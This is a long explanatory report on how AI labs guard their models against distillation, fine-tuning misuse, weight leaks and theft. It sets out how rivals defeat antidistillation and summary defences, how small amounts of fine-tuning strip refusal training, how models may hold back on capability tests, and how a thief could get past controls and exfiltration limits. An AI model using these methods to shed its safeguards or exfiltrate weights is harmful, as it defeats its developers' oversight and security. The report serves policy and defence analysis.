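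DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-weight model had the opposite result, with distillation performing far better. The teacher, R1, was much stronger than the student, whereas most students in Javaheri and colleagues' comparison learned from a model with only 14 billion weights. A student probably gains more from a much stronger teacher, which is also why a rival would want to distil a leading model.

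The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data obtained through distillation. The answers may have cost little, as the $60,000 example shows, but the cost of the research that DeepSeek could skip by using them matters more. Just Security similarly argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

The accusers also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and some people take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as evidence that the restrictions have failed. If that progress depends on American models, the restrictions look more effective. Anthropic had access to the traffic, and its interest doesn't make its counts wrong, but its account of why Chinese models improved deserves more scrutiny than its account of who sent the requests.

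Distillation has probably saved these companies a lot of time and money, particularly in teaching models to write software and work as agents. But the public evidence doesn't show that it is the core of their strategy. Even with answers from Claude, they still needed strong base models, large numbers of chips and people who could make reinforcement learning work.

### Making answers worse for training

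If a lab can't keep rivals from getting answers, it can try to make the answers less useful to them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine methods of doing this in March. The teacher was an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, and the student was an older Alibaba model with 7 billion. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation, altered them in various ways, and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version.

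| Change to the answers | Student's mathematics score | Student's programming score | Teacher's mathematics score for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

Most of the changes hurt customers more than they hurt the student model. Only removing the worked steps did the student much harm, and that also ruined the service for anyone with a mathematics question. Jiang concludes that an answer useful to a customer is also useful for distillation.

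The defence was supposed to remove the working and keep the final answer, so it shouldn't have changed how often the teacher was right. But the teacher's measured accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which suggests that the defence damaged many of the answers or that the scoring missed them. The student may therefore have done badly because it trained on bad answers, rather than because the reasoning was missing. Alibaba had also reported that the student scored 75.5% on a closely related test before any distillation. If that figure is comparable, training on the teacher's unaltered answers made the student worse at mathematics, so there was no improvement for the defences to prevent.

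Antidistillation sampling is a subtler defence that changes how the teacher model chooses its words. It uses a stand-in student model to estimate which tokens would make a real student worse, and favours those tokens. In the original tests, it cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Those tests assumed a rival who asked each question once and trained on every answer without filtering.

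In June, Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with slightly more determined rivals, using 5,231 school mathematics problems and a student model with 3 billion weights. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers restored much of the lost accuracy. At the defence's mildest settings, a rival who could send two requests per problem, and ask again when an answer was wrong, recovered almost all the lost accuracy. Letting the rival choose the first word of each answer added about 5 percentage points, regardless of the number of requests.

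Libon and colleagues argue that developers who claim a defence works should state how many requests the attacker can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it control or see. A lab can't easily stop a rival from repeating a request, because honest customers also ask again when they get a bad answer. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic no longer lets customers choose how a model's answer begins.

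In September, Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can undo the damage antidistillation sampling does to a student model. They trained a very small student on answers from a teacher protected this way. At settings that cut the teacher's own performance by 10% and 30%, the student did worse than one trained on normal answers, but the gap almost disappeared after both students went through reinforcement learning. The damage lasted only at a setting that cut the teacher's performance by 86%, which would make the teacher too weak to sell.

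They then tested summaries, the defence the large labs rely on. They had a weak model expand each summary and final answer into a plausible reasoning trace, and trained a 3-billion-weight student on the results. The expanded trace didn't have to match the teacher's real reasoning, as long as the student could learn from it. With answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, the student did about as well after reinforcement learning as one trained on the full traces. The attack also worked on Gemini Flash 3.6, though they had no full traces from that model for comparison.

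All of these student models were small, and Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics. A summary may omit more important information when an agent works on a program for hours. But the accused developers have far more computing power than a university group and already routinely use reinforcement learning to train models, so a test that stops after distillation will probably make a defence look better than it is.

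Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts of real use to measure how much its summaries and paraphrases reduced the benefit of this training. ai.rud.is reports clear reductions on coding and cyber tasks and mixed results in biology. Javaheri and colleagues list this among the evaluations weakened by leaving out reinforcement learning. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to bypass them. A bug also weakened the paraphrasing for a few days after Fable 5's launch.

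### Blocking subjects and linking accounts

Refusing to answer at all works better when a lab is willing to close off a whole subject. Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cyber skills before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, but gave up because Fable 5's filters degraded the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. The filters protected Fable 5's cyber skills, but Zhipu could still get useful training data elsewhere. A lab also can't use this defence for ordinary programming or mathematics, because most customers pay for those.

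For these subjects, a lab has to recognise a campaign from the pattern of requests. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning is normal, but getting tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggests a campaign. Anthropic looks for such patterns, and for accounts that share payment methods and are active at the same times. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

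Javaheri and colleagues think this approach is more promising than altering individual answers, but they judge that labs still mostly discover campaigns after the fact. Linking accounts in real time is hard when resellers spread requests across countries and cloud providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI want companies to compare what they see, because one campaign may use several labs' models and switch routes automatically when one is blocked.

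The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That would spare most customers the loss of quality that Jiang measured, but a lab that suspects the wrong account would give an honest customer worse answers without telling them. The tests by Libon and Javaheri and their colleagues suggest that a mild alteration won't hold back a capable rival for long.

Even a well-timed ban only stops a rival from collecting more answers. Anthropic believes that Alibaba used Claude's answers in training Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic can close every account that Alibaba used, but Alibaba would still have the transcripts and the finished models.

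## Fine-tuning access

A customer with fine-tuning access trains the lab's model, but the lab keeps the weights. This differs from distillation, in which a company trains its own weights on the answers of a rival's model.

Suppose an insurer wants claim summaries in its own format. It can describe the format in a prompt, but it must include the description with every claim, because a prompt doesn't change the model. If the insurer instead fine-tunes the model on 2,000 old summaries, the tuned version uses the format without instructions.

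The insurer still has much less control than it would with the weights. The lab runs the tuned version, so it can filter requests, record them, and delete the version at any time. OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions whenever it retires the underlying model.

A full altered copy of a large model for every customer would take up a lot of storage, so providers often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. LoRA, a common kind, leaves a matrix of weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

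$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, they contain 131,072 weights in total, less than 1% as many. The lab can serve every customer from one copy of $W$ and load a customer's $B$ and $A$ when a request arrives. To remove a customer's version, the lab only has to delete that customer's $B$ and $A$.

### What the customer controls

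In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and the answers it wants, and chooses a few settings. Training makes each token of those answers more likely, by the same calculation as in distillation. This method suits tasks where someone can write a good answer. For qualities that people recognise more easily than they can write, such as tone, the customer can instead supply two answers to each prompt and mark the better one, as Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes.

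In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. Suppose an accounting firm's grader gives 1 point for the right tax bill, 0.3 for the right rule with an arithmetic mistake, and 0 for anything else. Four answers to one question score 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, an average of 0.4. In a common version of the method, training moves the weights in the direction

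$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

In this formula, $r_i$ is the score of answer $y_i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average score, and $\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction that most quickly makes that answer to the prompt $x$ more likely. Training reinforces the first answer, which has a weighting of +0.6, and pushes the model away from the others, which have weightings of −0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. The firm doesn't have to write example answers, but it needs a grader that rewards the qualities it wants.

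Some services, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, let customers write the training procedure themselves. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers supply their own data, training code and rewards, and Tinker runs the chips. Customers also choose the loss, the formula that measures how far the model is from what they want. They can therefore invent a training method or switch methods halfway. Fireworks AI, another provider, has withdrawn its ready-made reinforcement fine-tuning and now has customers calculate rewards in their own code.

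These services mostly use open-weight models, so the lab that made a model does not decide who fine-tunes it. Together AI promises customers of *Together Post-Training* "custom models you own".

### Why further training removes refusals

A lab usually waits until late in training, when the model has acquired most of its knowledge, to teach it to refuse certain requests. This makes refusal the most likely reply to those requests, but the model keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. More training can make refusal unlikely again.

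Someone with only prompting access has to find wording that gets an unchanged model to comply, and the lab can then block that wording for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to every later request, so the user doesn't need to find special wording.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little training it takes to make a model answer harmful requests. They collected 330 requests that broke Meta's or OpenAI's rules and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Before this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers rated 5 to 1.8% of the requests. After training on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, which cost less than $0.20, it did so for 88.8%. For a small version of Meta's Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% after five updates to its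 weights. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had learned to answer harmful requests in general, not just the ones they were trained on.

Harmless data can weaken refusals too. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. They suggest the model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Almost every example in a collection like Alpaca shows a model doing what the user asked. Larger adjustments at each training step generally weakened the safeguards more, so a careless customer could lose more of them than a careful one.

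GPT-3.5 Turbo is obsolete, but fine-tuning on harmless data can still make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026) simulates a provider fine-tuning a model on a customer's harmless data. The main experiments trained each adapter on 1,600 examples. Of 138 fine-tuned models, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning.

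The models in that study were open-weight. On a commercial service, filters would catch some of the harmful answers, so the result doesn't show how many would reach a customer of Google or OpenAI.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense, which automatic judges can't rate reliably for harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples from small models. The November study put incoherent answers in a separate category, so nonsense is less likely to have inflated its count.

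### What providers do about it

A lab can limit the damage by choosing which models customers can fine-tune. If they can tune only a small, old model and it stops refusing requests, they gain access only to what that model can do.

Labs also screen customers' training data, but this has proved insufficient. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes open fine-tuning interfaces as a continuing security risk. Screening also requires labs to inspect customers' private data, and it can block legitimate work. On OpenAI's community forum, one user complained that a reinforcement fine-tuning job had failed a policy check even though the dataset consisted of maths problems.

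The provider can also add examples of refusals to the customer's training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 refusals reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 reduced it no further. In both cases the tuned model remained much less safe than the original.

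The provider can test the tuned model before the customer uses it. Users of OpenAI's forum have reported fine-tuning jobs that failed an evaluation of refusals. Such testing can catch accidental damage, which screening the training data would miss because the data contains nothing harmful. Deliberate damage is harder to find. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst-rated answers to 4.2% of requests in their standard test, but to 63.3% under conditions that the test left out.

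Because the provider still runs the model, it can also filter prompts and answers. A filter that reads only text is unaffected by changes to the model's weights. Probes, which read a model's activations, might stop working because fine-tuning changes those activations. In the November study, probes given one harmful and one harmless request before fine-tuning scored the harmful one higher at least 99.8% of the time. The activations still carried the information needed to tell them apart after fine-tuning, even in models that had become less likely to refuse. A lab could therefore use a probe to block a request that the tuned model would have answered. But this evidence comes from models fine-tuned on harmless data, and probes may do worse against a customer who tries to defeat them.

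Labs can also choose which customers can fine-tune their models. When OpenAI opened o4-mini to reinforcement fine-tuning, it limited access to "verified organizations", according to its *Fine-tuning updates*. Verification makes it harder to fine-tune a model anonymously or to return after a ban. It doesn't prevent an honest customer from accidentally weakening the model's refusals.

### What the leading labs offer

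In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared the policies of eight companies. Google let customers fine-tune its flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed fine-tuning only of models older or smaller than their best. The institute noted safety measures on Google's and Anthropic's services. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their leading models, so anyone with enough chips could fine-tune them.

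A year later, none of the three labs with the strongest closed models appears to offer the public fine-tuning of its newest one.

| Lab | Open to fine-tuning, November 2025 | Open to fine-tuning, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku, and apparently nothing newer |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash-Lite and Pro | The newest are Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, in preview |
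| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano; o4-mini | Older models such as GPT-4.1, for existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and in July it cut off those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them, so a version trained just before the deadline may be available for little more than a week.

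OpenAI told developers that its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning, according to Tessl, a software company that reported on the change. Closing the fine-tuning service also spares OpenAI the work of policing it, whether or not that was a reason for the decision.

OpenAI has made narrower arrangements too. Microsoft lists reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a private preview. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and plans to retire it from its own API on 11 December 2026. Zi's *Fine Tuning the Enterprise* describes an OpenAI platform on which companies can tune reasoning models while the models use tools.

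Google, by contrast, has expanded fine-tuning access for its smaller models. It added reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026 and supervised fine-tuning a week later, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. But Google didn't announce fine-tuning for the more powerful Gemini 4 Argon when it released that model in October.

Google also sells Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model it has tuned itself for cybersecurity, which only approved customers can use. Customers can't decide what goes into its training, so Google can test one version instead of a separate one for each customer.

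### Cheaper training and its beneficiaries

Fine-tuning someone else's model keeps getting cheaper. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argue that this raises the risk of harm. They focus mainly on models that anyone can download, but say many of their arguments also apply to hosted ones.

Chan and colleagues give the example of small groups that want to carry out a chemical attack. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change what a group hopes to gain, which depends on its motives. But if a model with extra training in chemistry can coach the group, an attack becomes easier and cheaper, and some groups that couldn't quite manage one before would go ahead. Defenders can also use cheaper fine-tuning, for instance to monitor such groups, which would make attacks harder. Chan and colleagues think attackers would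 gain more than defenders, though they call this uncertain. They also don't know whether attackers could get suitable training data, and they thought the models of 2023 were too weak to help much.

The argument applies more to adding abilities than to removing refusals. Removing refusals already cost less than $0.20 in 2023, so cheaper computing makes little difference. Teaching a model a difficult skill takes good data and people who know how to train models, and AI may now be reducing the need for those people. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) that, in a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, the company's model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a small Alibaba model by itself in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. It prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its own mistakes. The tuned model's prediction error on new data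 was about 15% lower. This is one company's example with a small model, so it is little evidence of how well an AI could teach a dangerous skill.

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on a hosted service must get past the provider's checks and risks being noticed. They can avoid both by fine-tuning an open-weight model instead, so a lab prevents little harm by refusing fine-tuning access to a model that is no better than the open-weight ones. The lab has a much stronger reason to refuse when its model can do dangerous things that open-weight models can't.

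The same savings help people with specialised needs. Chan and colleagues point out that a central developer is unlikely to make separate versions of a model for hundreds of languages, and that fine-tuning has already helped adapt models to minority languages. Companies also fine-tune models to handle private knowledge. The software company C3 AI, for example, has an internal programming system that public training data doesn't cover. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that a model that could look up the documentation passed only 11% of the company's coding tests. Agents and tools brought leading models to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes.

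Fine-tuning can also save money at large scale. Airbnb uses a model to screen content for breaches of its pricing rules. The model handles thousands of requests a minute and has to respond to each within 200 milliseconds. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Gibson and Elmalaha, reports that a small fine-tuned open-weight model matched leading models on this task at about a hundredth of the cost.

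These are good reasons to allow fine-tuning in general, but Airbnb didn't need a leading lab's model for its task. Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and financial information, began with commercial models and simple fine-tuning. The models improved at the tasks the company chose but got worse at others, and it now trains an open-weight model more extensively. If labs close their fine-tuning services, customers like these can go elsewhere, though they may have to accept a weaker starting model.

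Safety evaluators have a stronger need to tune the newest models. When a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, it may lack the skill, or it may be refusing or holding back. If it passes after an evaluator trains it on 20 examples, it probably had the skill already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it a difficult skill. Similarly, in Qi and colleagues' experiment, training on 10 examples got GPT-3.5 Turbo to give hundreds of answers that those examples didn't contain.

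An evaluator who fine-tuned a model on 100,000 examples couldn't tell whether the training had uncovered an existing skill or created a new one. The result would still be useful, because it would show what a customer with similar data could do. Labs can let evaluators fine-tune a model without offering fine-tuning to the public.

### When a customer sells its tuned model

Suppose a lab approves a legal publisher for fine-tuning. The publisher tunes the lab's model on 50,000 annotated contracts and sells 300 law firms access to the result. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes deploying a tuned model at an endpoint (an address for requests) inside the customer's own cloud account, and the lab might do the same for the publisher. The law firms send their questions to the publisher's software, which forwards them to the endpoint.

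As with the security company's service built on Mythos 5, this is passed-on use only if the publisher hid the sale from the lab. Either way, the law firms are using a model the lab didn't design. The lab may have tested the original thoroughly, but the publisher fine-tuned it on contracts that contain thousands of examples of helpful answers and perhaps no refusals. A clerk at one of the firms might ask for help forging a signature page and get it, even though the original model would have refused. The publisher would have caused this unintentionally and might not know about it.

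The lab is probably better able to find the problem, because it already has tests for harmful requests and can run them on every tuned version before deployment. The publisher knows more about what lawyers legitimately ask for. If the lab's tests flag a question about forgery law, the publisher can explain why its customers need an answer.

A dishonest seller might remove the refusals on purpose and advertise a model that answers anything. Its buyers wouldn't need any skill, because the seller would already have done the work. But they would all depend on a single tuned version, so the lab could cut them off by deleting it, whereas Moonshot's relay of Claude's answers was spread over thousands of accounts. The seller would still have the training data, though, and could repeat the job through another account or give the data to someone else. The lab would therefore also have to stop the seller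 from getting approval again.

If the lab deleted the honest publisher's model, perhaps because one clerk misused it, all 300 firms would lose access. The publisher would keep its contracts and could tune another company's model. It could also prepare for a deletion by saving the tuned model's answers and training an open-weight model on them. If that copy were good enough for the law firms, the publisher could move them to it, and the lab could no longer see their requests or cut them off.

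## Giving the weights to selected parties

If the legal publisher had the lab's weights on its own computers, the lab could not delete the tuned model or cut off the 300 law firms. It also could not test the model for harmful answers or learn that a clerk had asked for help with a forgery. Labs accept these limits for a few recipients, such as a defence ministry that won't send its data to anyone else's computers.

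### What the recipient can do

The recipient can use the model in private. A hospital could ask it about patient records that it isn't allowed to send elsewhere, and nobody outside the hospital would have a log of the questions. The weights also come without the lab's filters, monitoring or account checks, so the recipient can build its own or do without them.

A party that holds the weights can also tune the model by any method and on any data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, contrast this with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which restricted the training material and required customers to upload it to OpenAI's servers. They add that a dedicated bad actor can dismantle the safeguards of a downloaded model for less than $200. For an organisation that has spent $200,000 on chips to run a large model, that adds less than 0.1% to the cost.

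A recipient who has the weights can also see the model's activations and the exact probability of every token, which labs have restricted or withheld from API customers. The recipient can try millions of prompts to get past the refusal training, with no account for the lab to ban. Some prompts that work may also work on the hosted version of the model, so a leak at one partner could weaken the safeguards that protect everyone else.

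The recipient can also copy the weights file. The copy works as well as the original, and the original stays where it was, so nobody will find a file missing.

Nobel and colleagues point out that a party given the weights doesn't get the training data, which it would need to retrain the model from scratch or change its architecture. They argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build a competitor to Llama 3, because the weights alone allow only tinkering.

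### What the lab can still do

The lab loses the income from charging for each request and its record of how people use the model. It also loses the ability to fix mistakes. If Fable 5's customers had held the weights in June 2026, Anthropic's new filter would have depended on each customer installing it, and anyone misusing the model would have declined to.

A contract can replace some of this control. It can limit what the recipient does with the model, let the lab inspect the recipient's computers, and require the recipient to delete the file when the agreement ends. But the lab can't confirm that the recipient has deleted every copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that licence terms are often hard to enforce, and cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. Meta had published those models for anyone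 to download. A contract with a named company is stronger than a public licence, because the lab knows whom to sue and the company has a reputation to lose.

The lab can also refuse to supply the next version to a recipient that breaks its promises. A copy of the weights doesn't improve on its own, and a year-old model is now far behind the best ones, so a bank or a software company would have good reason to comply. The threat is much weaker against someone who wanted the model for a particular task, such as finding flaws in old software, and already has a version that can do it.

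### More recipients, more chances of a leak

Each recipient is another place from which the file can leak. Suppose a lab gives its weights to $n$ organisations, and each has a probability $p$ of leaking them in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the probability that none of the organisations leaks is $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one leak is

$$P(\text{leak}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

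If $p$ is 2%, a level most people would associate with a careful organisation, the probability is about 18% for 10 recipients and 64% for 50. Extra years raise the probability in the same way as extra recipients, so if 10 recipients keep the file for five years, the exponent is again 50 and the probability is 64%. To keep the yearly risk at 10% with 50 recipients, the lab would need $p$ to be about 0.2%, a tenth of the level assumed here.

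The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody has enough data to estimate $p$. The formula also assumes that every recipient is equally careful. Suppose nine of ten recipients each have a 0.5% chance of leaking and the tenth has a 15% chance. The average is still about 2%, and the chance of at least one leak is about 19%, but without the tenth recipient it falls to about 4%. A lab would therefore gain more from finding its weakest recipient than from asking all ten to improve slightly.

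Independence is a stronger assumption, and it can mislead in either direction. Recipients often use the same cloud provider and software, so one flaw could expose all of them at once. If half of each recipient's 2% comes from a flaw they all share, the probability of at least one leak among 50 recipients is about 40%, because leaks tend to happen in the same year. This is better for the lab than the 64% under independence, since outsiders need only one copy and a second leak does little further harm.

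Deliberate theft, by contrast, raises the risk. Accidents strike recipients at random, but a thief can look through the list of 50, choose the one with the worst security, and move on to another if that fails. Each extra recipient gives the thief another option, and a $p$ based on ordinary carelessness will be too low. The formula also counts organisations, but people copy the files, and the risk is different when three people in an organisation can reach the weights than when 300 can.

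### LLaMA and miqu

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It took applications for access from academics and from researchers in government, civil society and industry. On 3 March a link to a torrent of the weights appeared on the message board 4chan. People download pieces of a torrent's files from each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

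Meta asked websites to remove copies, but anyone who already had the file could upload it again. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that rounds a model's weights to about four bits each so that the smaller versions of LLaMA can run on a laptop. Two weeks after the announcement, people with no research affiliation could use the model at home. Meta did not publicly identify the leaker. In July it gave its next model, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted it.

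The French company Mistral had a similar leak with far fewer recipients. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-weight model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the company offered only through its API. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described miqu as an old model made for a few selected customers. Mistral left the file online, and Mensch suggested on its page that the uploader consider crediting the company.

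Mensch also said that the leaked file had a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from. A lab can make one by slightly changing the weights in each recipient's file, or by training each copy to give a unique reply to a secret prompt. Mistral hasn't explained how its mark worked or whether it identified the customer. A mark can deter a recipient who knows about it from leaking the file, but it can't undo a leak. Two recipients who compare their files might also find and remove the differences.

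The uploader had posted only rounded versions of miqu, at about five bits per weight or fewer. Other users converted one of them back to the usual format to fine-tune it. The conversion couldn't restore the lost precision, but the model still worked well. A lab therefore gains little protection by giving its partners only a rounded version.

Mistral had built miqu by training Llama 2 further. This counts against the view of Nobel and colleagues that weights allow only tinkering. Mistral used its own data and a large cluster of chips to make a considerably better model, without having Meta's training data or changing the basic design. A recipient with similar resources could use the weights as a starting point for a competing product.

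Neither leak seems to have required hacking, since each apparently began with someone who had authorised access to the file. Mistral had chosen its business customers, but it had no control over whom they employed. These two cases don't show how often weights leak, because recipients who keep a file safe go unreported. Amazon and Google have run Anthropic's models on their computers for years without any publicly known leak of the weights.

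### Stealing the file

A lab that gives its weights only to trustworthy recipients can still have them stolen. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff make heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. A model in daily use is loaded on many machines, so a thief could still reach it even if customers can't.

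The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed theft of weights, but at least one probably occurred at a small company. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells an image generator, announced that intruders had broken into its code repositories, and files that appeared to be its models soon circulated as a torrent.

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published the standard study of weight theft in 2024. It describes 38 methods, in groups such as stolen passwords, tampered software from suppliers, physical break-ins, and bribery or blackmail of staff. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* gives the number as 40, probably from an earlier draft, and quotes RAND's finding that attackers are already using these methods. Most of the evidence for that finding comes from thefts of other kinds of data.

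RAND also defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
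| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND advises keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing how many people can reach them. A lab that gives the weights to partners does the opposite. Its own computers might meet SL4, but if one partner only meets SL2, a criminal syndicate with $1 million has a fair chance of getting the weights from that partner.

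METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every policy it reviewed commits the developer to better weight security as its models become more dangerous. Developers may not be able to keep these commitments. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" when it revised its safety policy in February 2026.

### What a thief would have to get past

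Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls, which ai.rud.is summarises. They are easiest to understand as obstacles to a single theft. Suppose a criminal tricks an Anthropic engineer into typing a password on a fake login page. The password doesn't work without the engineer's hardware security key, a small device that must be plugged in. Even if the criminal also gets the key, the system rejects any laptop that Anthropic hasn't authorised and refuses sensitive commands from unapproved network locations.

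The criminal might instead take over the engineer's laptop while the engineer is logged in. The most powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour, so this access doesn't last long. The network is divided into sections, which keeps an intruder in one from moving into another. The criminal can't install a copying program, because the machines run only software on an approved list. A second employee must approve any access to the weights. In case the criminal reaches the weights anyway, Anthropic restricts where its cloud storage can be and how fast data can leave. A central system looks for unusual behaviour throughout.

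These are only the main controls. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100, under a security standard that the company adopted in May 2025. The public version of the Risk Report omits caveats on six of the ten and doesn't show which six, so outsiders can't tell how many of the obstacles in this example have known gaps.

Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. This level of protection is closest to RAND's SL3, but Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders. It also excludes states that can combine several software flaws unknown to anyone else. Anthropic says that no leading developer can reliably stop those attackers. An engineer with approved access and a patient accomplice could get past many of the ten controls without breaking any of them.

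Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder. It is adding computers from several providers, some with weaker security than others, and it thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. Its own safeguards also make theft more attractive, because checking customers more strictly, hiding more of its models' reasoning and banning more accounts all raise the price a rival pays for each useful answer.

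This last argument is persuasive, partly because of how Anthropic sells its models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief who took the public model's weights would also have the restricted model. Distillation could never give a rival that much. The contractors who misused an API key in April 2026 never reached the weights, and Anthropic could shut them out. But a company that sold a stolen model would risk someone recognising it, as users recognised miqu. A government that has its own chips and wants to use the model quietly is a greater threat.

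### Limiting how fast data can leave

A file of weights is enormous compared with most things that thieves steal, and a lab can turn this to its advantage. The time needed to send a file of $S$ bytes over a connection that carries $B$ bits per second is

$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, transferring 1 terabyte takes about 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish in one evening after the staff went home. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 9 days, which gives the lab much more time to notice and stop it.

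Customers would hardly notice such a limit, because text uses very little bandwidth. A token is about four bytes of English, so even a 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry roughly 300,000 tokens per second. The limit would have to be higher for images and video.

A thief could cut the nine days to about three by rounding the weights from 16 bits to 5, as in the best version of miqu. If each of 100 machines had its own 10-megabit allowance, a thief who controlled all of them could send the whole terabyte in 2.2 hours, so the lab has to limit the combined rate as well as the rate for each machine. Smaller models also take less time to steal. One with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and would need only 31 hours. Someone with physical access could avoid the network and carry the file out on a pocket-sized drive.

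The lab also has to send its own files between data centres and to its cloud partners, so its limits need exceptions, and a thief would look for those first. Anthropic called its limits preliminary when it introduced them.

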